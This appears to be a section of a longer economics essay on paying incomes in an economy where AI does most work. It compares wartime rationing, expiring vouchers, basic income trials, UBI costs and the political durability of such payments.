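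### Clothing coupons in wartime Britain

Britain rationed clothes from June 1941. Customers paid with both cash and coupons. Each adult received 66 coupons for the first year and about 48 a year after that. At the lower rate, a man could buy a shirt every 20 months and an overcoat every seven years, according to the official history, *Civil Industry and Trade*.

The first coupon prices followed a physical measure, as energy prices would. A yard of woolen cloth cost three coupons and a yard of other cloth two, regardless of demand. Shoppers soon found bargains such as coupon-free furnishing fabric, which they could sew into dresses. The Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, began requiring coupons for most of that fabric. It also raised the coupon price of shoes when leather ran short and lowered the price of cuffless trousers, which were unpopular. Its pricing had moved from something like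 the Technocrats' rule partway back toward supply and demand.

Equal coupons also suited some people better than others. The Board gave extra coupons to more than two million children and to pregnant women, and then, under political pressure, 60 to every underground miner. Other workers compared their awards with the miners'. "The more we strove after accuracy, the deeper we floundered in complexity," one official wrote. In the second year the Board gave all 12 million manual workers ten extra coupons and let works committees distribute a further pool in the heaviest industries. The committees used about half the coupons the Board had expected and often returned the rest. The energy certificate would have needed fewer such exceptions because it bought nearly everything, so a miner who needed more trousers could have bought them and spent less on books.

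Selling coupons was illegal, but people did it. In *Rationing returns* (Roodhouse), a jazz trumpeter recalls paying women in pubs sixpence to a shilling for a coupon and reselling it in richer districts for three shillings or more. The women, many of whom had large families and little money, got at most a third of the final price. They would probably have got more in a legal market. In February 1944 a court sent a Nottingham man to prison for a month for selling his children's coupons, according to Hansard (1944), the record of Parliament.

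Most sharing took place within families. The Ministry of Information's *Pooling of Clothing Coupons in Families* reports a 1942 survey of about 4,600 workers in selected trades, in which 70% of the men and 53% of the women pooled coupons with relatives. In December 1945, the Ministry surveyed demobilized men and women, who had spent only about 1% of their coupons on people outside the family. They may have kept quiet about illegal sales, but the pooling suggests that a strict ban on gifts would mostly catch parents, children and spouses.

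Fraud was harder to contain. In the first year, 800,000 people said they had lost their coupon books, and the Board replaced 27 million coupons. Claims fell to about half a million after it began to require a signed declaration, a shilling stamp and, from people who had been careless, a list of their clothes. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Clothing Coupons* (1946), a government solicitor told a court that London printers were forging coupons by the hundred thousand. In the United States, officials estimated that 5% of gasoline sales involved fake stamps (*Black Markets during World War II*).

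Electronic accounts would make forgery much harder, but they would not create the public support on which British rationing depended. The official history attributes rationing's success to bluff, since officials checked far less than people supposed, and even more to the goodwill of a public that thought the scheme fair and necessary to the war. Adams and de Zwarte's *Rationing in Britain during World War II* describes a June 1942 survey of 2,047 people in which more than half approved of food rationing and only 14% were dissatisfied. Ministers had also promised that rationing was temporary. A government that permanently banned gifts and savings would have to give people another reason to comply.

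### Vouchers with a deadline

Several East Asian governments have handed out expiring vouchers to raise spending in a slump. The number of vouchers used doesn't show whether total spending rose, because a family that buys $100 of groceries with a voucher can save the $100 of wages it would otherwise have spent on them.

| Program | What people received | Time to spend it | Share that was new spending |
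|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1999 | 20,000 yen for each child in eligible families and for many elderly people | Six months | 20–30% in the first month, 10% over three or four months |
| Taiwan, 2009 | NT$3,600 for everyone | About eight months | About 25% |
| South Korea, 2025 | 150,000–450,000 won each, then 100,000 won for all but the richest tenth | About four months at most | About 20% |

The first Japanese figures come from *Did the Shopping Coupon Program Stimulate Consumption?* (Hori, Hsieh and colleagues, 2002), which compared families with different numbers of children. The share fell because families that had bought more at first cut back later. *Did Japan's shopping coupon program increase spending?* (Hsieh, Shimizutani and Hori, 2010) found an increase only in spending on semi-durable goods, which include clothes. The Taiwanese estimate, from *Understanding Consumption Behavior*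 (Kan, Peng and Wang, 2017), relies on what people reported in a survey.

The Bank of Korea surveyed 1,536 recipients after the first Korean payment and 1,010 after the second, according to Kim's *Report assessing the economic impact of livelihood recovery consumer coupons*. The poorest fifth increased their spending by an amount equal to 25% of the voucher's value, and the richest fifth by 17%. Yet people had used 89% of the first vouchers within four weeks, Asia Business Daily's *BOK* reports. Sales at participating shops rose by more than recipients' spending did, by about 31% of the money paid out through credit cards, perhaps because some customers had switched from shops that did not take the vouchers.

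Unlike these studies, *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2023) compares an expiring voucher with an otherwise identical one that lasts. In this French experiment, households received prepaid cards worth €300. Some cards had no restrictions, some expired after three weeks, and some lost 10% of their balance every week. Within a month, households with the unrestricted card raised their spending by 23% of the card's value, and those with the expiring card by 61%. People with expiring or shrinking cards often paid by other means while the card still had enough money on it, so they were not simply using the card in place of other money. A short deadline can therefore raise spending, at least when the money is small and unexpected.

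Other rules can also raise spending. *“Quick Response” Economic Stimulus* found that digital coupons in a large Chinese city brought in $3 of customers' own money for every $1 of subsidy. But the coupons required a minimum purchase, which steered people toward expensive options and favored big firms.

More spending helps in a slump, when shops have goods they can't sell. At other times, people may just buy things they hardly want. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found this pattern in US government agencies, which usually lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. In the last week of the year, the agencies spent nearly five times as much as in an average week, and the computer projects they bought then were of lower quality. Households might be more careful with their own income, but they too would have to choose between making a poor purchase and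 letting the money expire.

Wartime Britain reduced such rushes by releasing coupons in stages and letting most stay valid after the year ended. The Technocrats could similarly have given people different expiry dates, perhaps based on their birthdays.

### The stamped notes of Wörgl

The German merchant Silvio Gesell wanted money to lose value gradually, so that its owner would gain nothing by holding it. In July 1932 the Austrian town of Wörgl, with about 4,200 people, tried his idea. It paid for public works partly in its own notes, and whoever held a note at the end of the month had to attach a stamp costing 1% of its value. The town accepted the notes for taxes and kept ordinary schillings in reserve to redeem them for a small fee. Unlike energy certificates, the notes could be transferred freely.

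Supporters report that unemployment in Wörgl fell by a sixth to a quarter while it rose in the rest of Austria. The central bank had the notes withdrawn in September 1933. American towns also issued stamped notes, as did Alberta in 1936.

Wörgl's success is poor evidence that the stamp helped. On average, only about 5,500 schillings in notes circulated, or 1.3 per resident, and stamping them all cost 55 schillings a month. The notes let residents pay overdue taxes, and the town used the revenue to hire people to build roads and a bridge. Paying them with borrowed schillings might have worked as well. A fair test would have compared Wörgl with a similar town that paid for the same works with notes that kept their value.

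John Maynard Keynes admired Gesell but saw that people could escape the stamp by saving in something else, such as bank deposits, foreign money or jewelry. The Technocrats' plan avoided this objection by abolishing all other money. A government that paid an expiring income alongside ordinary dollars would still face it, because anyone with both could spend the expiring money and save the dollars.

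### An energy quota that people can sell

The modern proposal most similar to the certificate is a personal fuel quota. The environmentalist Mayer Hillman proposed one for Britain in 1991, and the economist David Fleming developed his own version a few years later. Under Fleming's *tradable energy quotas*, every adult would receive an equal, free allowance of units, while firms and the government would buy theirs at auction. Drivers and householders would pay money for fuel and also surrender units according to its carbon content. The total number of units would shrink every year, and people could sell those they didn't need.

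Suppose Ruth, a nurse who drives to night shifts from a village, and Sam, who lives in a small city apartment, each receive 100 units a month. Ruth would pay at least 60p each for 30 more units, on top of the price of the fuel itself. Sam values his last 30 at no more than 10p each. If he sells them to her for 30p each, he gains at least £6 and she gains at least £9, and together they still use 200 units.

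An egalitarian can reply that what people will pay depends on what they have. Ruth might instead be a rich woman heating a swimming pool, and Sam might be sitting in a cold apartment because his rent is due. Roodhouse finds that British officials rejected tradable coupons for this reason during the war, fearing that people would stop believing in equality of sacrifice. But by 1947 some senior Treasury officials liked a plan for post offices to buy and sell units for imports such as gasoline and tobacco, because "if you are vicious you pay through the nose for the privilege", as one of them put it, and poorer people would collect the money.

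The egalitarian reply is strong in an emergency, when a government needs everyone to accept the same hardship, but weaker as a case for a permanent rule. A ban on the sale would keep Sam's apartment warmer, but he would still owe the rent. In 1941 the economist Michał Kalecki suggested a compromise in which the government would buy back unused coupons at a fixed price. Poor families could then have raised cash without selling coupons on the black market.

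The British government reviewed personal carbon trading in 2008. It saw no insurmountable technical obstacle, and found that 71% of low-income households would gain because they used less energy than average. About two million would still lose, for example because their homes were poorly insulated. The government called the idea ahead of its time and did not pursue it. It doubted that the public would accept a scheme, and estimated that one would cost £700 million to £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run, or about £20 to £40 per adult. A committee of MPs criticized the decision.

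The cost mattered because a simpler policy would have nearly the same effect. Suppose the government charges 30p on every unit of fuel and pays each adult £30 a month. Ruth uses 130 units, pays £39 and is £9 worse off. Sam uses 70, pays £21 and is £9 better off. The trade left them in the same position, but under this policy the government only has to collect money from fuel suppliers instead of keeping a carbon account for every adult. A quota limits the total amount of fuel more reliably, though the government could also limit it by auctioning permits to the suppliers.

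### When people have no other income

Most of the gain from selling a quota would disappear under the certificate, because Ruth could spend more of her energy units on transport and fewer on clothes. She still could not pay a neighbor for help or move income from one period to another.

Suppose she receives 45,000 units every two years, as on the invented continent, and usually spends 40,000. In the third period she needs 55,000, perhaps because she takes up an expensive hobby or wants to travel to see a dying friend. If she could save, the 5,000 units left over from each of the first two periods would cover the difference. Because they have expired, she is 10,000 short. The Technocrats would have provided housing and medical care separately, which removes some of the largest irregular costs, but others would remain.

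The vouchers are weak evidence on this problem because their recipients also had wages they could save. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money, is a closer comparison. A single recipient who has more than $2,000 in countable savings loses the benefit, and that limit has not risen since 1989. Someone who depends on the benefit therefore can't put aside $6,000 for a major repair. Congress partly acknowledged this problem in 2014 by creating special savings accounts for people who became disabled when young.

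Prisoner-of-war camps are a rare example of equal incomes in goods. The economist R. A. Radford, a former prisoner of the Germans, described in 1945 how men who received much the same Red Cross parcels began trading almost at once. Nonsmokers swapped cigarettes for food, and cigarettes became money. Most prisoners gained from the trade, and some became middlemen. But when several heavy smokers became malnourished after selling their food, the camp banned trade in German rations for a time.

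The camp's ban protected what people needed to survive and left them free to trade the rest. A government could likewise make part of each person's income impossible to sell or borrow against, and let them save, give away or lend the rest. Letting people give away income differs from letting them sell their capital shares, because someone who gives away this month's money still receives next month's.

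Savings need not disrupt a production plan either. In most periods, some people would spend old units while others saved new ones, and the two would roughly cancel out. Demand could exceed the plan if everyone spent their savings at once, but planners could limit the excess to 10% by letting people carry over no more than a tenth of one period's share.

### Who can see the purchases

Like Fezer, the *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* lists tracing people's movements as one use of the certificate, and it compares the record to the trail that credit cards leave. The comparison is only partly fair, because people who use credit cards can also pay in cash.

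People now have the same worry about *programmable money*, digital money whose issuer can limit when, where or on what people spend it. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen held a lottery for 50,000 payments of 200 yuan in the country's digital currency, which the winners had to spend within a week at about 3,400 shops. The European Central Bank has promised that a digital euro would never be programmable in this way. In January 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from issuing a digital dollar, partly on privacy grounds.

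Only some of the certificate's rules require surveillance. A card can expire without anyone knowing who holds it, as gift cards do. But a ban on transfers requires an identity check, and limits on what people buy require a record of the goods. Britain's coupons illustrate the drawback of anonymity. Nobody could tell where a loose coupon had come from, so shopkeepers were supposed to cut coupons from the customer's own book. Yet in the Wartime Social Survey's *Investigation into Retailers’ Difficulties*, which surveyed 988 shops in August 1941, about a fifth of the shops said that more than 20% of their customers brought loose coupons.

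Surveillance and control matter more when an account holds someone's whole income. If an official wrongly blocks a shopping voucher, its owner can still buy food with wages, but someone who lives on certificates would have nothing to spend. Fezer ruled out cutting anyone's purchasing power, but the people running the accounts would have to obey that rule, and anyone they wrongly blocked would need a court that could act within days.

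The Technocrats could have collected less information and still planned production. A store could tell the shoe industry that it had sold a pair of size 11 shoes without naming the buyer, and tell the accounts office to deduct 23 units from the buyer's balance without saying what the buyer bought. The two records would need to go to separate offices and omit the exact time of sale, or someone could match them.

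## What do unconditional payments do, and what would they cost?

Ordinary cash avoids most of the problems of expiring claims, since people can save it, give it away and spend it without telling anyone. Researchers have also tested it much more thoroughly. One of the American trials began because Sam Altman believed AI might make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the trial.

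In that trial and three others, a lottery determined who got the money, so researchers can compare recipients with similar people who did not get it.

| | United States | Germany | Finland | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | 107 people aged 21–40 living alone, nearly all with jobs | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | Every adult in 195 villages, about 23,000 people |
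| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month in place of minimum unemployment benefits | About $23 a month, or $500 almost at once |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Two years | Twelve years, two years or a single grant |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got no monthly payment | About 173,000 others on the same benefits | 100 villages that got nothing |

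### Work

The American recipients worked a little less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that their labor market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points and that they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut back by about as much. Households earned about 29 cents less for each dollar they received, so getting $950 a month more than the control group left them about $675 better off. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They took slightly longer to find work when unemployed, but did not end up in better jobs. The paper also cites two American trials of smaller payments, $333 and $400 a month, that found no effect on employment.

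In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found that German recipients were employed at the same rate as the comparison group, but reported working about 1.3 hours a week less. Both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026).

The two trials disagree less than these results suggest. Hours fell by about the same amount in both. With only 107 recipients, the German trial can rule out a change in employment of more than five percentage points, but not a fall of 3.9 points. The Germans also had more to lose by leaving work, since 94% of them had jobs at the start, compared with 58% of the Americans.

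Finland tested whether unemployed people would take more jobs if they could keep their payment afterward. Normally, someone who finds work loses part of the gain to taxes and lower benefits. The trial reduced that loss by 23 percentage points of earnings for a full-time job, but *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in days worked in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group. But by then the government had tightened the job-search rules, mostly for the control group, so the payment may not explain the whole difference.

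In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly set up 12-year payments to every adult in 44 villages and two-year payments in another 80. Adults in 71 more villages got a single grant. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the three groups after about two years, when all had received roughly the same amount. In the villages with 12-year payments, people worked as many hours as before but moved from paid farm work into their own businesses, mostly shops. The net revenue of businesses in those villages rose by about half.

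The single grants helped businesses at least as much as the 12-year payments did, and the two-year payments helped noticeably less. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to start-up costs. A grant can pay for a shop's first stock immediately. People who expect 12 years of payments have reason to save for that stock, and many more of them joined savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the pot. People whose payments will soon stop have less to gain from a shop that needs more stock later. However, the grants improved mental health less than the monthly payments did, perhaps because people who had invested the money had nothing to fall back on. Where machines can undercut almost any small business, the security of monthly payments might be worth more than the chance to open a business.

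### Well-being

The American and German trials do conflict on well-being. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German payments raised mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, sense of purpose by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.43. A gain of 0.31 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Results added in March 2026 show that the overall gain had hardly shrunk eighteen months after the last payment. The American recipients felt better than the control group in the first year but were level with it by the second.

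Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that the Germans lived alone and could spend the money as they liked. The American payment went to households with three members on average, or about $333 per person. The researchers also point to Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net, which let recipients spend the money on travel and friends instead of medical bills. The Americans were worse off to begin with, and 32% had a disability, according to ACF, a US government agency.

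The Finnish results support the safety net as an explanation more than living alone. Finland, like Germany, has universal health care, but the Finns in the trial lived in households of 2.4 people on average. The trial raised their disposable income by only about €1,550 a year, yet *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) found that their use of psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants, fell by 8% to 11%. It found no effect on other kinds of health. The comparison with Germany is only suggestive, because prescription records and questionnaire answers measure different things.

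The Finnish researchers disagree about what helped. Hämäläinen and colleagues credit the extra money, because most recipients kept claiming unemployment benefits and still had to follow the rules for them. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues) puts more weight on autonomy and relief from bureaucracy. It reports the fall in drug purchases only among men, whereas *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* (Hiilamo and Oberndorfer, 2025) reports that no group benefited more than another.

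Most of the Finnish gains faded after the payments stopped, but the German gains lasted, perhaps because the German recipients had built up savings. They saved about €455 a month more than they otherwise would have, or about €16,000 over the three years. Few people on Finland's minimum benefits could have saved that much.

Part of the gain measured in the German trial may reflect disappointment in the control group. More than two million people applied for the trial, and those in the control group knew they had missed out on €43,200. Their sense of purpose fell during the trial, which accounts for about half of the measured gain. Bohmann and colleagues consider disappointment an unlikely explanation, and it would probably have worn off within four and a half years.

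### Why an economy without jobs is a different test

The American and European payments were temporary, so quitting a good job would have been risky. People might work much less if the money were certain to continue for life. But Vivalt and colleagues found that the Americans used nearly all of each payment right away, by spending more or working less, instead of spreading the benefit over later years. People who treat a temporary payment this way might not change much if it became permanent. The 12-year payments in Kenya could help show whether longer payments reduce work more, but the published results cover only the beginning.

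Outside donors funded three of the trials, and the Finnish payments mostly replaced benefits that the state was already paying, so no recipient paid a new tax to cover the cost. A tax on earnings would have given them another reason to work less. Paying 107 people also can't change wages in a country of more than 80 million. In the Kenyan villages, where every adult received money, wages in farming and construction rose. Employers elsewhere might also have to offer more for unpleasant work if everyone could afford to refuse it.

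The largest gap in the evidence is that recipients lived among people with jobs, and most recipients could find one. Bohmann and colleagues cite research showing that work provides a daily structure, company, status and a shared purpose as well as pay. They suspect that the Germans' well-being rose partly because they kept working. A payment that replaced a lost wage would not replace any of those other benefits. The Finns come closest to the case of mass unemployment because they were out of work when their trial began. The money helped them, but being unemployed may feel different when nearly everyone is. A better test would recruit people whose occupations had disappeared and pay them enough to live on for ten years.

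### When it no longer matters that people work less

Critics usually object that unconditional payments make people work less, which today adds to the cost of the payments. In the German trial, the government lost about €90 a month in taxes and social insurance contributions for each recipient, so a payment of €1,200 cost about €1,290.

If machines could do every job, the cost would disappear. In the invented town, when a machine costs $50 a day, a worker's wage is also $50 a day. If all 100 workers quit, employers would hire 100 more machines for the $5,000 a day they had been paying in wages. Output would stay the same, and nobody else would be poorer.

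The objection could be strongest just before that point. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, people remain the scarce input as long as some essential tasks need them. If machines did everything in a hospital except nursing, a nurse who cut her hours would leave expensive equipment idle. A government that introduced large payments too early could therefore slow the growth that was supposed to pay for them.

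Once work is no longer needed, the payments' effects on health and on how people spend their days matter more than those on hours worked. The health effects can be very large where people are poor. Infant mortality fell by 48% in rural Kenyan households that received cash from GiveDirectly, according to a working paper described by TIME (2026). Finland's results suggest a smaller and narrower benefit where everyone already has medical care and a minimum income.

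The price of scarce things also matters more. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices near the Kenyan villages, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. But the value people there put on their land rose by more than all the money they had received. Some of that increase reflected new buildings and other improvements, and some may reflect a belief that the villages had become better places to live. These households owned 1.7 acres on average, so they gained. Tenants in a city with too few homes would lose part of their payment to higher rents.

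### The cost of $12,000 a year

Paying each of about 270 million American adults the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch paid would have a gross cost of $3.24 trillion a year, or 9.8% of the country's $33 trillion output.

Most people would pay back some of their payments in taxes. Americans' personal income is roughly $27 trillion a year, so a 12% flat tax on all of it, on top of existing taxes, would cover the payments. Someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $12,000 and receive $12,000. The table divides adults into five equal groups with illustrative average incomes.

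| Group of adults | Average income | New tax | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $25,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | +$9,000 |
| Second fifth | $45,000 | $5,400 | $12,000 | +$6,600 |
| Middle fifth | $70,000 | $8,400 | $12,000 | +$3,600 |
| Fourth fifth | $105,000 | $12,600 | $12,000 | −$600 |
| Richest fifth | $255,000 | $30,600 | $12,000 | −$18,600 |

The three poorest groups together gain about $1 trillion, and the other two lose the same amount. This transfer is the net cost, which is 3.1% of output and less than a third of the gross cost. In Germany, supporters of a basic income estimate that 83% of people would gain, 7% would break even and the top 10% would pay, according to DW.

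The net figure measures how much income moves from some people to others, but the gross figure determines the tax rate. Someone in the middle group gains $3,600 overall but still keeps $120 less of the next $1,000 they earn. The rate would have to be higher than 12% if the tax excluded income that the present income tax leaves out, such as employers' contributions to health insurance.

Falling wages would raise the net cost. If total income stayed the same but all of it went to the richest fifth, the payments would still cost $3.24 trillion, but four out of five adults would pay nothing back. The net cost would rise to $2.6 trillion, or 7.9% of output. UBI's supporters can fairly say that the gross cost exaggerates the burden today, but the gap between gross and net cost narrows as machines replace workers.

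A payment of $12,000 is also too small to replace a wage. It is below the US poverty line of about $16,000 for a person living alone. A payment of $30,000 would cost $8.1 trillion, or 24.5% of output, which is about as much as all American taxes raise now. Ending some existing benefits would free up money, but the people who rely on them would gain less from the payment.

Growth would make a fixed payment easier to afford. The next table shows the position after ten years, assuming prices and the number of adults stay the same.

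| Yearly growth of output | Cost of $12,000 each | Cost of $30,000 each | Payment that would cost 9.8% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% of output | 20.1% | $14,600 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 15.1% | $19,500 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 9.5% | $31,100 |
| 26% | 1.0% | 2.4% | $121,000 |

After ten years of 2% growth, which is close to normal for the United States, payments of $30,000 each would still take a fifth of output. After ten years of 10% growth, they would take about the same share as $12,000 payments would today. The last row matches Musk's growth forecast. At that rate, payments fixed at $12,000 would be trivial to afford but would fall far behind other incomes.

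### Paying with newly issued money

A government could also create the money, as Musk has suggested, instead of raising taxes. Economists describe the effect with the equation

M × V = P × Y

where M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year that people spend each dollar, P is the price level and Y is output.

If the velocity of money (V) stays the same and output grows by 2% a year, the government could add about $460 billion, or $1,700 for each adult, to the $23 trillion money supply in the first year without raising prices. Covering the whole $12,000 this way would take growth of about 14%. These estimates are generous because they assume that banks, which also create money when they lend, add none.

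V can change too. If people are worried and save their payments, each dollar changes hands less often and prices rise less than they would if V stayed constant. If people expect inflation, they spend sooner and prices rise more.

New money can also increase output when workers and shops have spare capacity. *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The grants came to over 15% of the local economy, yet prices hardly rose, and each dollar added about $2.50 to local economic activity. But the money came from donors and was not newly issued, and shopkeepers could use it to buy goods from outside the area. A government that prints its own currency receives no such outside funds. If people spend the new money on imports, the currency is likely to fall and make those imports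 more expensive.

Even when rising output keeps average prices steady, some people can lose. Suppose the average household spends 30% of its budget on rent and the rest on goods made by robots. If those goods become 30% cheaper while rents rise by 70%, the average household's cost of living doesn't change, and official inflation is zero. But a tenant who spends half of their income on rent would need 20% more money to live as before. Printing less money would do little for that tenant if rents rose because of a shortage of homes.

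## Would the payments last once workers have lost their bargaining power?

A government that pays every adult $12,000 a year could later decide to stop. People have good reason to believe a promise of income if whoever made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Employers pay wages on time because their workers would otherwise leave, and politicians who cut pensions may lose the next election. If machines did all the work, people could no longer threaten to leave their jobs and would have to rely on votes, courts or property to secure the payments.

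### Why states share income

Governments need people to produce goods, pay taxes and fight wars, so they have reasons to build schools and listen to complaints. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove these reasons one by one without anyone planning it. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would lose little revenue if its citizens became poor. It would also need fewer soldiers, who can refuse orders. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the parliament building, an order that drones would have carried out. Meanwhile, the owners of AI would have more money for lobbying, and governments would take their threats to move abroad more seriously.

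Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little extra revenue from teaching children to read. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and 30% of Norway's, while taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect AI to push other countries in the same direction as the oil states. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI will not run out and could replace officials and soldiers as well as workers.

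Oil states differ greatly, however. Irwin and colleagues wrongly list Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. Between 1971 and 2010, the death rate of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil tend to build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did when he came to power during a rebellion.

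This offers limited reassurance, because a ruler who pays only out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it started and cheap armed drones could defeat it.

### Why a threat is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, model a rich elite governing a poor majority that can seize the country's capital in some years but not in others. The elite can offer money in a dangerous year, but everyone knows the payments will stop in the next safe one. The elite can make a lasting promise only by giving the poor the vote, since the poor will then set taxes themselves.

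Suppose the elite can afford to give each poor person S dollars a year and does so only in dangerous years. Let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. To someone who starts in a dangerous year, the promise is worth the same as a steady yearly income of

S × [1 − β(1 − q)]

Suppose S is $10,000, β is 0.95 and a revolt would bring each poor person the equivalent of $6,000 a year. If one year in ten is dangerous, the promise is worth $1,450 a year, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If nine years in ten are dangerous, it is worth $9,050, and they will take the money. People who can threaten the elite nearly all the time may therefore get payments without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth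 century, created a welfare state so early. As *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) points out, Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

British history broadly fits the model. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that a growing number of skilled workers also reduced inequality, and that changing values and competition within the elite probably helped to widen the vote, especially for women. *Crisis without Collapse* cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution rose.

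One of the model's assumptions fits the history less well. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* reports later research finding that states could not have collected redistributive taxes before they widened the vote. Elites may have avoided setting up tax offices that a later government could use against them. Modern governments have tax offices, but employers do much of the collecting by withholding tax from wages. This history supports Irwin and colleagues, who want governments to start taxing AI while they still have reasons to.

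If drones could defeat any revolt, the poor in the example would gain nothing by rebelling, and the elite would have no reason to offer them money or the vote. But citizens of today's democracies already have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that nobody can take it away, although they note that coups happen. If that assumption held, a majority with no wages could vote itself larger payments than today's voters would support. However, drones that could defeat any revolt would also make it easier to ignore or cancel an election.

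### Votes, property and switches

The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* mentions retirees as a counterexample to the pessimistic argument, calling them the most powerful group in Western countries even though they have no jobs. They are numerous and vote often, and younger people who expect to grow old have reason to support their pensions. So people can keep an income without working, at least where elections count. But retirees live in countries that still need workers, and many own homes and shares, so they are weaker evidence that payments would last if nobody worked.

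Votes protect an income only if voters can remove the people who set it. Under the Technocrats' plan, a lifelong income would have depended on the goodwill of directors whom the public could not dismiss. Drago and Laine put more trust in established democracies. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil stayed that way, while most others became less democratic.

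*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50%. It considers extreme concentration of power among a few people much more likely than everyone losing control. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would become powerless, but it offers no reassurance to a family that owns nothing, and the essay accepts that only a small fraction of people would have significant capital. The reply therefore strengthens the case for universal basic capital, which would make everyone an owner.

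The essay also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, using AI to help. That may work for a technical problem, but not for a loss of bargaining power, because the longer people wait, the less power they have to demand a solution.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a way to replace the strike. The state would give each citizen a key to a share of computing power that only that citizen could activate or lease to others. One person withholding a key would have little effect, but if a third of citizens withheld theirs, a third of the shared chips would stop. Unlike a check, the key would let people retaliate against a government that cheated them. However, someone would have to guard the data centers, and a government willing to break its promises might also disable the key system. Owners could also build other chips that needed no keys.

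Drago and Laine want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, because they doubt that institutions alone will be stable. Their plan would preserve bargaining power for longer, but not indefinitely if machines eventually do every job better and more cheaply.

Public payments can also give the state power over the people who receive them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who depend on the state for their income would find it harder to oppose the government, because it could threaten to stop a protester's payments.

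### What happened to real payments

Governments have paid or promised equal incomes before, and their records show some of the ways such promises fail.

| Scheme | Source of money | Legal protection | Payment to each person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | A fund built from oil revenue | The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend | $1,200 in 2026 | The fund has grown, but dividends have been below the legal formula since 2016 |
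| Iran, from 2010 | Higher energy prices and the state budget | An ordinary law, with no link to prices | 455,000 rials a month | Inflation destroyed most of its value |
| Norway, since 1996 | A fund built from oil revenue | An ordinary law and a spending rule | None | The fund pays for roughly a quarter of the budget |
| Alberta, 1935 | No adequate source | None, and the province lacked power over money | $25 a month, promised | The monthly dividend never arrived |
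| Marshall Islands, since 2025 | A trust fund financed largely by the United States | An agreement with the United States governs the fund | $200 every three months | Too recent to judge |

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a fund whose principal the state can invest but not spend. The fund began with $734,000 and is now worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). An ordinary law sets the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income for the last five years, takes 21%, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $24 billion in five years, the formula would pay out about $2.5 billion, or just over $3,900 each for 640,000 people.

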